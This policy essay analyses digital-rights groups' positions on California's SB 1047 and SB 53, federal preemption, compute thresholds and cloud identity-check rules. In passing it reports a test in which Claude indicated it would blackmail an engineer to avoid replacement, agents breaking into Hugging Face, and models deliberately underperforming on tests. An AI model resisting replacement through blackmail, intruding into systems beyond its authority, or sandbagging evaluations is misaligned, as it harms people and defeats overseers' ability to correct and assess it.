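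Mozilla and its co-signers were more persuasive about modified models. The bill required developers to consider what others might do to their models after release, and in June the Assembly committee doubted that they always could. The committee cited OpenAI guidance suggesting that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, can begin to change a model's behavior. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. The bill kept the original developer responsible until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as the threshold for original training.

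The final bill still required developers to test for the risks of such modifications. A company that runs its model on its own servers can manage this because it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but an open-weight developer can do neither. Brookings, which defends the bill, reports that committed users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepts that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care, but adds that existing negligence law might lead to the same result. The objection that the bill would discourage some open releases is therefore valid, although the claim about a kill switch is not.

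The letter's criticism of the compute threshold is weaker. The three organizations expected startups and universities to pass the threshold before long, and asked for it to be updated regularly in consultation with the open-source community. The Assembly committee's June amendments had already provided for yearly updates and input from open-source developers. The letter also did not mention the $100 million minimum, which only the Legislature could lower.

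Mozilla returned to the threshold in a statement issued as the bill was on its way to Newsom. It thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes", but objected that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee thresholds without a requirement to update them "as AI proves safe". This is only partly correct, because the final text required the agency to issue new regulations every year and aim them at models posing a significant risk of critical harm. However, it did not explicitly require a threshold to rise once models above it prove harmless. Mozilla also feared more broadly that the bill would make AI more closed and more concentrated in a few large companies, and therefore less safe. It asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives", which amounts to asking for a veto.

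### Groups with no recorded position

The records reviewed here show no position on SB 1047 from CDT, the ACLU, EPIC or Access Now. None of them appears among the supporters or opponents that the two committees listed for the April and June hearings, though those lists predate the August amendments. In the Senate analysis, "CDT" stands for the California Department of Technology. The August letter from Mozilla and its partners cites a civil-society letter on open models from CDT's website, but that letter was written for a federal consultation and is not evidence of a position on SB 1047.

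Unlike EFF, Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group that also campaigns on data privacy, wrote favorably about the bill in the spring. It asked readers to imagine that, 20 years earlier, companies like Facebook had been required to show that their products were safe.

### Critics who wanted a stronger bill

Some critics thought the August amendments had ruined a good bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote *California SB 1047* for the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit they founded to promote AI safeguards, especially disclosure of training data. Their article does not represent EFF, Mozilla or digital-rights groups in general. They had admired the original bill because it created a duty of care and an agency to enforce it. By late August, they wrote, pressure from technology companies had removed the agency and left the Attorney General able to sue only after a model caused harm. They compared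 this to holding an oil company accountable for negligent drilling only after a spill.

They were right that enforcement had become weaker. Brookings agrees, and traces the most significant change to a request from Anthropic. But the final text still allowed lawsuits before any harm had happened. An imminent threat was enough for a civil penalty. The bill also let the Attorney General sue over any violation, and it listed court orders as a separate remedy that didn't require harm. Kohler reads it the same way, though Brookings reads it more narrowly, as requiring harm to be at least imminent. On the broader reading, the state could have sued over a missing safety protocol before anything went wrong.

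Eleveld and Jaisimha did not ask for a veto. They hoped SB 1047, if it passed, would be a foundation for later laws, but feared that legislators would treat AI regulation as finished. EFF had also worried that the bill would displace other work on AI, but it wanted the safety rules removed, while Eleveld and Jaisimha wanted them restored.

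## Did they accept the disclosure laws that followed?

The California Legislature listed no digital-rights groups among the opponents of SB 53. Several privacy groups registered support, while EFF, CDT and Access Now were not listed on either side. Five months before the final vote, CDT had asked for mandatory disclosure in comments on the report that legislators later used to write the bill. EFF has defended states' power to pass AI laws when Congress and the White House have challenged it, but that does not amount to support for SB 53.

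### From safety determinations to published plans

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a critic of SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Senator Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

SB 1047 would have required developers to judge whether a model was safe enough and prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 sets no such standard. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident or for breaking its published framework, though a vague framework contains few commitments to break.

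SB 53 also dropped the parts of SB 1047 that EFF had criticized most. The committee's summary lists no identity checks on cloud customers, no required shutdown capability and no safety determination under penalty of perjury. SB 53 kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster that EFF favored, only as a plan that depends on a later appropriation.

Legislators weakened the bill further over the summer in response to its opponents. The table compares the amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis with the September text.

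| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $100 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state's emergency office |
| Unauthorized access to model parameters | Company reports every case | Company reports cases that cause death or injury |
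| Shutdown | Company discloses whether it can shut down models it controls | No such disclosure listed |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of safety incidents |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires a safety framework and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The version the Legislature passed in 2025 was stricter in some respects. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days, and it protected contractors as well as employees. Fines for breaking its transparency rules could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In a July comparison of the two bills, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed independent audits among RAISE's requirements,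 but its September comparison omitted them. Both comparisons predate Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on the bill, so the enacted law may differ.

### Who took a position on SB 53

The supporters of SB 53 listed in September include Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center. Oakland Privacy is the best comparison with EFF because in 2024 both groups had asked for amendments to SB 1047 before they would support it. The Transparency Coalition also supported SB 53, although its founders had complained a year earlier that amendments had ruined SB 1047, and SB 53 was weaker than the amended bill. The opponents were business groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

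EFF, CDT, Access Now, EPIC, the ACLU and Mozilla appear on none of the lists. The lists may be slightly out of date, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to respond to the last amendments. They cover only SB 53, so they don't show what these groups thought of RAISE.

After Newsom signed SB 53, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) described it in EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* as "a pared down version" of SB 1047 and noted that it dropped several testing and safety requirements. They did not say whether they approved of SB 53, although they praised a browser privacy law in the same article as a "landmark bill".

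### What CDT asked for

In its April 2025 comments on the working group's draft report, CDT wanted regulators, including state regulators, to ensure transparency because it did not trust voluntary commitments to last. Companies promise different things and measure the same risk in different ways, which makes comparison difficult. They can also abandon a promise when it becomes expensive. CDT pointed to reporting that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on its significant new models.

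CDT expected developers to be more tempted to withhold information as their models became more capable. A more capable model may earn more money, so delaying its release to prepare disclosures costs more. It may also have dangerous abilities that its developer would rather not publicize. Anthropic later made a similar argument to California legislators, writing that without SB 53 companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Its account of the incentives agrees with CDT's, though Anthropic already published safety disclosures and stood to gain if its rivals had to do the same.

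CDT also feared "transparency-washing", meaning token disclosures that require little of a developer and hold nobody accountable. To prevent this, CDT wanted companies to reveal how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release and what they will do if a serious risk appears. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover both.

The law does less to satisfy CDT on testing. CDT thought a rating such as "low" or "medium" risk had limited value by itself, and wanted enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat a company's tests. It noted that the research group Epoch AI had tested OpenAI's o3-mini on the same mathematics benchmark as OpenAI and obtained substantially different results. The July text of SB 53 would have made developers state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The September text dropped that requirement and requires summaries.

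Business groups had argued that detailed disclosure would help attackers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared disclosing how companies protect a model's parameters from theft to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The comparison is fair for those protections but less convincing for most test methods, although a full account of a biological-weapons test could also be dangerous.

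CDT went further than the draft report on outside testing but did not ask for a mandate. The draft recommended legal protection for independent researchers but left out third-party risk assessments before release. CDT asked the working group to consider how to "incentivize" developers to give qualified evaluators early access "where warranted". This is consistent with Samir Jain's praise for voluntary testing in 2026. In the audits that legislators removed from SB 53, auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol. Removing them weakened enforcement, but CDT had been asking for a different kind of check, in which outsiders examine the models.

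CDT also noticed that developers increasingly change their models through frequent small updates, each too minor for a new report, though the combined effect on risk may be considerable. It suggested reports at regular intervals. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year but ties the public reports to new or substantially modified models, so a series of small changes could still go unreported.

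CDT did not object to compute thresholds. It was "encouraged" that the draft discussed supplementing them with costs and other measures, and it wanted more research on how to decide which models a law should cover. It was optimistic about incident reporting and believed that companies could share important information about how people use their models without compromising users' privacy. Like a government license, a disclosure law of this kind mostly collects information about developers, so it does not raise the surveillance concerns that EFF had about SB 1047.

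### When the state compels a company to speak

CDT ended its discussion of transparency with a warning about the First Amendment. Freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, so a law that forces someone to "speak a particular message" usually faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Courts are more lenient with some disclosures, especially when a business must give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product.

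CDT cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about another California transparency law. That law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, but it did not tell them what to remove. The social media company X sued, and a federal appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It is hard for a company to define hate speech without taking a position on a political dispute.

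California could best defend SB 53 by pointing out that the reports cover facts about a product, such as which tests a company ran and whether a model has injured someone. It could also point out that developers choose their own safety standards, but a similar freedom did not save the social media law. The duty to explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks is more vulnerable, because a developer that considers such risks far-fetched could argue that the state is forcing it to speak as if they were real.

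CDT noted that courts accept some disclosure laws and asked the working group to word its proposals so that they would survive a constitutional challenge. A legislature could therefore meet CDT's speech objection by drafting the law carefully, while still requiring disclosure.

### The fight over preemption

Congress can also override state laws through preemption. A 2025 bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it would have barred states from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the original provision included no federal rules to replace those laws.

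EFF opposed the ten-year moratorium because it would have prevented states from acting even if Congress did nothing in that time. EFF argued that the industry had changed greatly in the previous three years and that state lawmakers had to be able to respond to new problems. It also wrote that many state proposals struggled to balance innovation and speech against consumer protection and equal opportunity, and that it "supports some bills to regulate AI and opposes others".

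The moratorium failed, but by November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress. EFF opposed that attempt too, and said it would have the same concerns about a standalone bill or an executive order. It argued that a broad moratorium would favor "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules".

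President Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing federal agencies to challenge or neutralize state AI laws. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) listed the order's exemptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Frontier safety is not among them, though the order leaves room for more. KQED expected legal challenges because only Congress can override state laws.

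The next proposal targeted laws like SB 53 more directly. On June 4, 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix (2026) reported in *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* that critics had objected to its preemption of state laws on the development of frontier models. EFF's earlier letter seems to apply to this draft, because it opposed preempting "stronger state AI laws" in future legislation as well as in the defense bill. The word "stronger" suggests that EFF might accept a federal minimum that states could exceed.

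These documents show only EFF's position, not CDT's or Access Now's. CDT wrote in April 2025 that state regulators had a "vital role" in AI transparency. That view is hard to reconcile with a ban on state AI laws, but CDT's comments did not discuss preemption.

In 2024, EFF asked California to remove nearly all the developer rules from SB 1047, and a year later it defended the state's right to enact such rules. These positions are compatible because EFF can defend a state's power to regulate without supporting every law the state passes. The moratorium would have blocked laws on automated decisions, which EFF favors, as well as frontier laws. But having argued that states must be free to respond to emerging issues, EFF can't easily welcome preemption of a frontier law it dislikes.

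That reasoning is harder to defend against the June 2026 draft than it was against the moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment considered universal preemption unnecessary for now but named national security risks as an obvious place for Congress to start. A model that can help build a weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, so the case for one national rule is stronger for these risks than for hiring software. EFF could accept federal control of frontier safety and still defend state laws on employment or housing, but its letter did not make that distinction.

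California has accepted part of the case for uniform rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 prevents local governments from regulating frontier models. The law also lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A federal law based on the same principle would leave California's protections in place and would probably meet the terms of EFF's letter.

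### EFF on the "kill switch" order

On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued an executive order asking experts to consider independent audits and an emergency shutoff for frontier models, two ideas that legislators had left out of SB 53. The order does not yet require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later he named four advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment. One proposal would place independent verifiers inside frontier companies to check their safety frameworks and evaluations, as *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reported. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed included both audits and a shutdown requirement.

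EFF responded on the day of the order. Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, welcomed it as a way for California to lead "a much-needed dialogue" and acknowledged that people in the state felt "real anxiety" about AI. They wrote that the most immediate concerns were harms already happening, beginning with biased algorithmic decisions about employment, rather than "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence".

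Welcoming a discussion does not mean endorsing a kill switch. In 2024, EFF had objected that SB 1047 did not clearly limit who could demand that a cloud company shut down a customer's model. Any shutoff that officials could order would raise the same question.

The term "sci-fi" fits only some of the dangers California has tried to address. SB 53 also covers models that give expert-level help with weapons or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and neither danger requires a superintelligence. There is also some evidence on loss of control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a test in which Anthropic's Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, after learning that he was having an affair. The committee acknowledged that such behavior had appeared in research settings and that experts disagreed about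 the size of the risk.

EFF has better support for its complaint about priorities. In the session that produced SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work. It would have required employers to tell workers and applicants when they used such systems, and barred them from relying on a system alone to discipline or dismiss someone. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji report that Newsom called the notice requirements "unfocused" and suggested that new state privacy regulations might solve the same problems. Nothing in his explanation suggests that SB 53 had displaced the bill. Still, California enacted the bill on catastrophic risk but not the one on employment decisions, the harm EFF's statement mentioned first.

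## Do they object to drawing the line by computing power?

The groups that have commented on compute thresholds have mostly asked for better ones. Mozilla wanted SB 1047's threshold updated as the technology changed, and CDT was interested in supplementing compute with other measures. A coalition of open-source organizations asked the European Union for a threshold in 2023, before the AI Act had one. Access Now and EDRi concentrated on police and border uses of AI, though they also wanted duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The strongest evidence against the current American threshold comes from a developer, Anthropic.

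### How a model reaches the threshold

A standard estimate of training compute needs only two facts about a model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is approximately the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

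Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24, operations. The table compares this model with a larger one trained on the same amount of text, and with BLOOM, an open multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built with a French public supercomputer.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against the American 10^26 |
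|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM: 176 billion parameters, 366 billion tokens | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 percent | 6 percent |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 times the threshold | 36 percent |

The largest of these would face the EU's heaviest duties but would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. California and New York both set that threshold at 10^26 operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). CSIS traces this high figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

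The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and developers reward the good ones. Generating those attempts takes computing power even when developers discard most of them, so a law has to specify which operations count.

The two lines also have different legal effects. Under SB 53, a model below 10^26 is not a frontier model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act only presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 has "high-impact capabilities", which would make it a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the line that it considers equally capable. Developers of other general-purpose models below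 the line still have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data.

### What Access Now and EDRi asked for

In July 2023, as negotiators worked on the final text of the AI Act, Access Now, EDRi and more than a hundred other organizations issued a joint statement that dealt mostly with how AI is used. They wanted full bans on remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd, and bans on predictive policing and several uses of AI against migrants. They also wanted anyone deploying a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights first.

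In the same statement, the groups asked for clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI. They feared that duties better suited to the original developers would otherwise fall on smaller providers and users. Their request had no size limit, so it would have covered a startup's general-purpose model as well as OpenAI's. It doesn't show what the groups thought of the 10^25 threshold, which negotiators added later that year.

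In March 2024, Access Now said the finished Act failed human rights and was a victory for industry and law enforcement. Its complaints were again mainly about surveillance, including exemptions for police, migration authorities and national security. EDRi called the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws a major rollback of protections. The proposal left the compute threshold unchanged. Its main change for AI was to delay the rules on high-risk uses, the part of the Act these groups had worked on most.

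Access Now and EDRi ask for duties on developers, while EFF focuses on uses. Their position is closer to that of Mozilla's Mark Surman, since a European hospital using an American model can't fix faults that entered it during development. They could therefore object that a threshold leaves out too many models, which is nearly the opposite of American critics' complaint about SB 1047.

### The open-source coalition of 2023

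Six organizations took a different approach in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper for the same negotiations. The signatories were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. Some of them aren't digital-rights organizations or nonprofits. Hugging Face is a company, as is GitHub, Microsoft's hosting service for open-source software.

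They were responding to the European Parliament's draft, which put the same duties on developers of every "foundation model", roughly the Act's later category of general-purpose models. They wrote that several hundred open models already fit the definition and that many came from volunteers or universities. The draft required a quality management system, which needs staff who know both the law and the technology. It also required developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had operated for nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity that could have taken on that duty.

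The coalition proposed two tiers instead. All foundation models put into service or on the market would have to meet baseline requirements for transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were "commercially deployed or reach a particular threshold". The EU's new AI Office would set the threshold based on current research and review it periodically.

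The final Act has a similar structure, though that doesn't show the paper caused it. The coalition did not propose a number or say the threshold should measure compute. Under its commercial test, a volunteer project could have avoided the heavier duties, while a small company selling a modest model might not have. A pure compute threshold spares the small company but catches a very large nonprofit project.

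One of the paper's practical complaints is also relevant to compute thresholds. Open projects usually train on somebody else's machines, so the coalition argued that only the owner could accurately log the resources used. That is a good objection to detailed energy reporting, but it matters less for a threshold, because a project that knows its parameter and token counts can estimate its compute without the logs. BLOOM was so far below 10^25 that even a large error in the estimate would not have put it over the threshold.

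### Does the number age badly?

Any cutoff on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary, including SB 53's $500 million revenue test. A more serious problem is that a fixed compute threshold will cover harmless models if computing gets cheaper and miss dangerous ones if training methods improve. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would burden relatively benign models. Mozilla and its partners had the same worry about SB 1047.

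*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is much better evidence than the outside estimates people had relied on. A leading developer was therefore making some of the world's most capable models with less computing power than American legislators chose as the threshold for a frontier model.

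The comparison holds only if Anthropic and the laws count the same operations. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The House bill also includes fine-tuning. The EU's count is at least as broad, and the Act's preamble mentions computing used to generate synthetic training data. If Kaplan's figure had covered only the first stage of training, the models might still have crossed the line once reinforcement learning was added. However, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on X that the figure includes this later training. If so, most of the year's Claude models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

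Anthropic probably remains covered. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. One such model is enough to bring a company with Anthropic's revenue under SB 53's main duties. But the law requires a public report at release only for models above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a smaller Claude without a report, even if it were more capable than an older model the law covered. Anthropic may well publish one anyway, as it did before SB 53.

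By Nesov's rough numbers, the gap could widen quickly. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient, so a model of the same ability would now need only 10^26. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10^25, well below the American threshold but still above the European one. These are an outsider's guesses, though the direction fits Kaplan's disclosure.

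Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates the count further. SB 53 covers changes to an existing model but does not clearly add the larger model's training to the smaller model's total. If it does not, a company could produce a very capable model with a modest total. The EU partly addresses this by counting the computing power used to generate synthetic data, but that can be a small fraction of the computing power used to train the larger model.

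In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. Yet that summer, according to the California State Assembly, legislators had narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold. They expected the dangerous models below the threshold to come from companies behind the leaders, and did not foresee that a leading company would make most of its new models below it.

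Changing the compute threshold would not fix every gap. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The compute threshold concerns the model, but the reporting threshold concerns the incident and the harm it causes, so a law could cover every model at OpenAI and still leave out an incident of this kind.

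### Who may move the line?

Another possible objection is that if the threshold has to change, an agency given the power to change it could lower it until it covered almost anyone. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* came closest to raising this problem. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures, including the one for fine-tuned models. If the agency adopted no regulation in time, the original definition would have stayed in force.

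Even so, the agency could not set the bill's minimum costs, so it could have lowered the compute threshold considerably without the bill covering a startup that spent $5 million.

Mozilla had nearly the opposite complaint. It wanted regulators to update the thresholds and worried that they wouldn't. In their 2023 paper on the AI Act, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which joined Mozilla's earlier letter on the bill, had also asked for a threshold that regulators could revise. These requests are consistent, but they assume that a regulator would listen to open-source developers. A regulator that reads Kaplan's figures might instead lower the threshold, and a rule requiring regular updates would give it repeated chances to do so.

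An earlier version of SB 53 would have authorized the Attorney General to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California State Assembly, but legislators removed that power before the final vote. State officials can now only recommend changes to the frontier-model definition. This protects developers from an overreaching agency, but it also keeps the threshold at 10^26 until the Legislature passes a new law.

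The EU takes a middle course by letting the Commission amend its threshold to reflect technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms, while allowing the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, to block the change. The House bill sensibly protects small developers by letting regulators only raise its financial tests, but a similar limit on the compute threshold would prevent the reduction that Anthropic's disclosure shows is needed.

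### Is compute the wrong thing to measure?

Someone who accepts the number and trusts the regulator might still object that compute measures a model's capability, while harm comes from how the model is used. EFF's general approach to AI suggests this objection, although its letter on SB 1047 did not criticize the threshold. The open-source coalition's paper gives the example of Lensa, an app that turned personal photos into flattering illustrations. Reporters found that it produced sexualized images of women. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, an image model trained with far less computing power than either threshold.

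No plausible compute threshold would have caught that harm, or the facial recognition that Access Now and EDRi want banned in public spaces. The objection is therefore decisive against a law that relies on compute alone to regulate all AI. It has less force against the AI Act, which regulates high-risk uses separately and applies its compute threshold only to general-purpose models. Laws on use also leave a gap, because they can punish someone who uses a model to attack a hospital only after the attack, and the developer may have been the only party able to prevent it.

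A better way of measuring capability would answer part of the objection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss is a closer measure of what a model can do than the number of operations used to train it. But Kaplan notes that it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies also rarely share the data. The proposal concerns voluntary limits between developers, and turning it into law would require regulators to agree on a test text and keep it out of the training data.

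The main argument for using compute is that a developer can easily calculate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, and know whether the law applies. Developers can't do this with the classified tests in the federal government's voluntary review. A company can also make a model perform badly on a test more easily than it can hide a very large computing bill.

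A high compute threshold spares small developers because they can't afford to reach it. An Nvidia H100 chip, running at about 40 percent of its peak speed, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, and 10^25 about $14 million. Few startups and almost no universities could pay the first amount for a single training run. A well-funded startup could afford the second, so the EU's 10^25 threshold catches more of the models that American law now misses, but it also covers some smaller companies.

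The defense works only if the threshold is a first filter and other criteria determine what happens next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's academic working group, similarly considered compute the most attractive cost-based threshold for the time being, but better combined with other measures for most purposes. The AI Act already provides for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. SB 53 also has a second filter, a revenue test, but it can only exempt developers from the main duties and cannot add a dangerous model that used too little compute.

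California may add another tier. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, the standards would apply regardless of how much compute a model uses. In 2023, the open-source coalition asked for a baseline covering all foundation models, but it also warned that mandatory outside auditors would be too costly for volunteer projects. If California requires independent testing of everyone, open-source developers may value a high compute threshold more than they did when they were asking for updates to it.

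## Why do they resist identity checks on cloud customers?

CDT has objected more to how cloud companies would share and keep customer records than to identity checks themselves. In April 2024, CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that it supported the aim of keeping malicious foreign users off American cloud services. But it argued that a proposed rule would make cloud companies break federal privacy law by reporting customers to the government, and would make them keep too much information for too long. CDT filed the comment alone, so it doesn't show what EFF or Access Now thought of the rule.

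### What the Commerce Department proposed

The proposal for identity checks began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, link that order to the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers connected to Russia entered American government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Industry resistance stalled the plan early in the Biden administration. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI revived it and added reports on the training of large models. The two orders led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office, to propose a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

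The text, archived in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have worked as follows:

1. Before opening an account, the cloud provider finds out whether the customer is a "U.S. person". It does the same for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or has substantial control over it. If all of them are U.S. persons, the other duties don't apply.
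2. If any of them is foreign, the provider collects that person's name, address, place of use, payment details, email address and telephone number, and verifies the identity. It also records the internet address, date and time of each access to the account.
3. The provider keeps these records, with a copy or description of any identity document it relied on, for at least two years after the account closes or someone last uses it.
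4. Under section 7.308, a provider has 15 days to tell the department about any deal it knows of that might let a foreign person train a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" could help with hacking or other malicious cyber activity.

The report would contain the customer's identity, payment details and access records, along with the estimated number of operations and the planned dates of the training run. The provider would also have to describe how the customer protects the model's parameters and disclose any unauthorized access to them in the previous four years.

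Only the training report depended on the size of the job. The identity checks had no minimum and covered free trials and virtual private servers, which are small shares of a machine that individuals often rent to host a website. Providers also had to make sure foreign resellers ran the same checks. If the department found that a foreign person was using American cloud services for malicious activity, it could restrict or prohibit that person's accounts or those of customers in a whole country.

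A search found neither a final rule nor a withdrawal. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* (2024), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the proposal as "processing consultation", the stage it reached when comments closed on April 29, 2024. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity checks without a new order.

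### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

CDT's main legal argument concerns the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 statute that limits when providers may give customer records to the government. *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024), which CDT cites, made the same argument six days before CDT filed. Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado had been a federal prosecutor before handling law enforcement matters at Google, so the objection didn't come only from campaigners against surveillance.

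The SCA covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". The proposed rule defined IaaS as a service that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", so most cloud companies would fall under both. The SCA forbids these companies to give the government a customer's name, address or means of payment unless officials first obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant, or an exception applies. CDT adds that records of internet addresses may require a court order rather than a subpoena. Section 7.308 would have required companies to send all of this information to the department without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

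The department could not easily rely on its emergency powers. The rule rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that gives presidents broad authority over foreign transactions. Salgado and Litt argue that the law's general terms do not override the SCA, which is later and more specific, and that Congress could have written an exception for presidential emergencies into the SCA but did not. The SCA's existing emergency exception requires an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and a customer planning to train a model does not meet that requirement.

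This is a strong argument, and the department's proposal did not mention the problem. The argument is weakest on consent, another of the SCA's exceptions. CDT says this exception does not apply but doesn't explain why. A cloud company could write consent to disclosure into its contracts and turn away any customer who refused. A court might well reject consent that a government rule had forced the company to demand, but CDT would have to make that case. The SCA also protects these records only if the service is open to the public. A company that builds a computing cluster for one AI developer under a private contract might not be covered, and some of the largest training runs take place on such clusters.

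The process CDT wants is not always demanding. CDT notes that officials could use a subpoena in a criminal investigation, an administrative subpoena where one is available, or a national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The SCA mainly adds a requirement that officials ask about a particular customer for a particular reason. That protects the many customers nobody suspects, but it also defeats the purpose of section 7.308, which was to tell the government about training runs it didn't know about. Officials can't subpoena the records of a customer they have never heard of, and CDT does not suggest another way to find one in its comment.

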